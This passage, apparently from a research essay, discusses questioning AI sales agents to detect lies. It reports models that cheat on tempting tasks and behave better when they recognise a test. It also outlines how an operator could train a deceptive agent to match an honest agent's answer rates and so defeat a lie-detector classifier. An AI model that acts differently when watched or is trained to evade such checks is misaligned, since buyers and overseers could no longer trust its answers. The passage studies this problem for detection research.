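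A small experiment on a newer model fits this explanation. In peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task designed to tempt it. With one added line identifying the task as part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior, it cheated in 7%. The same line reduced cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. peralice describes these quick tests as tentative. The added line revealed what was being measured as well as that the task was a test, so the result doesn't contradict Hsu and Arnesen's.

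These experiments support the idea that a question informs the answerer, and they suggest that what it reveals about purpose matters most. A buyer who asks about a two-day stoppage in March reveals a purpose, and some current models change their behavior when they learn the questioner's purpose. But none of the experiments gave a model a specific fact to hide from a questioner who had evidence, so they don't show how well a sales agent would infer what the buyer can check.

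Reading the agent's reasoning wouldn't always reveal such an inference. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) is about models that respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. It says that in their reports, developers typically measure awareness by having another model look for mentions of testing in the reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on the institute's pre-release tests of models, that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

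### A liar trained against its questioner

The equilibrium analysis describes a liar optimized to get past a known questioner, and none of these experiments tested one. The deceptive agent in the Italian game had only instructions. Cooney and colleagues trained their models to keep secrets but not to defeat the detectors, and they call training models to do so an important next step.

Questions with no right answer seem to be a weak test of honesty when the operator knows them. Pacchiardi and colleagues hoped that even a sophisticated liar would struggle with such questions, because it couldn't tell which reply would look honest. But the operator can ask an honest agent each question many times, record how often it says "yes", and train the deceptive agent to match. Fresh questions would make this harder, though the buyer would then have to learn how honest and deceptive agents answer them.

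Two related findings suggest that such training could work. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on documents explaining how evaluations are designed. The models then scored as safer on safety tests, though their reasoning never mentioned being tested. An operator might similarly train a model on a description of a buyer's usual questions. Candussio and colleagues also cite work by Cundy and Gleave, who found that using a lie detector in a model's training could produce either honesty or evasion.

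In a direct experiment, one team would receive the buyer's questions and classifier and train an agent to be accepted. The buyer's team would then collect newly labeled lies, retrain its classifier and choose new questions, and the two teams would repeat this for many rounds. If the buyer has no evidence and the agent can lie without difficulty or penalty, the copying argument predicts that the classifier's accuracy will fall toward chance. If accuracy settled well above chance, some part of lying would have to be hard for a model to disguise, and the buyer could use the remaining accuracy as a first estimate of how much its questions are worth.
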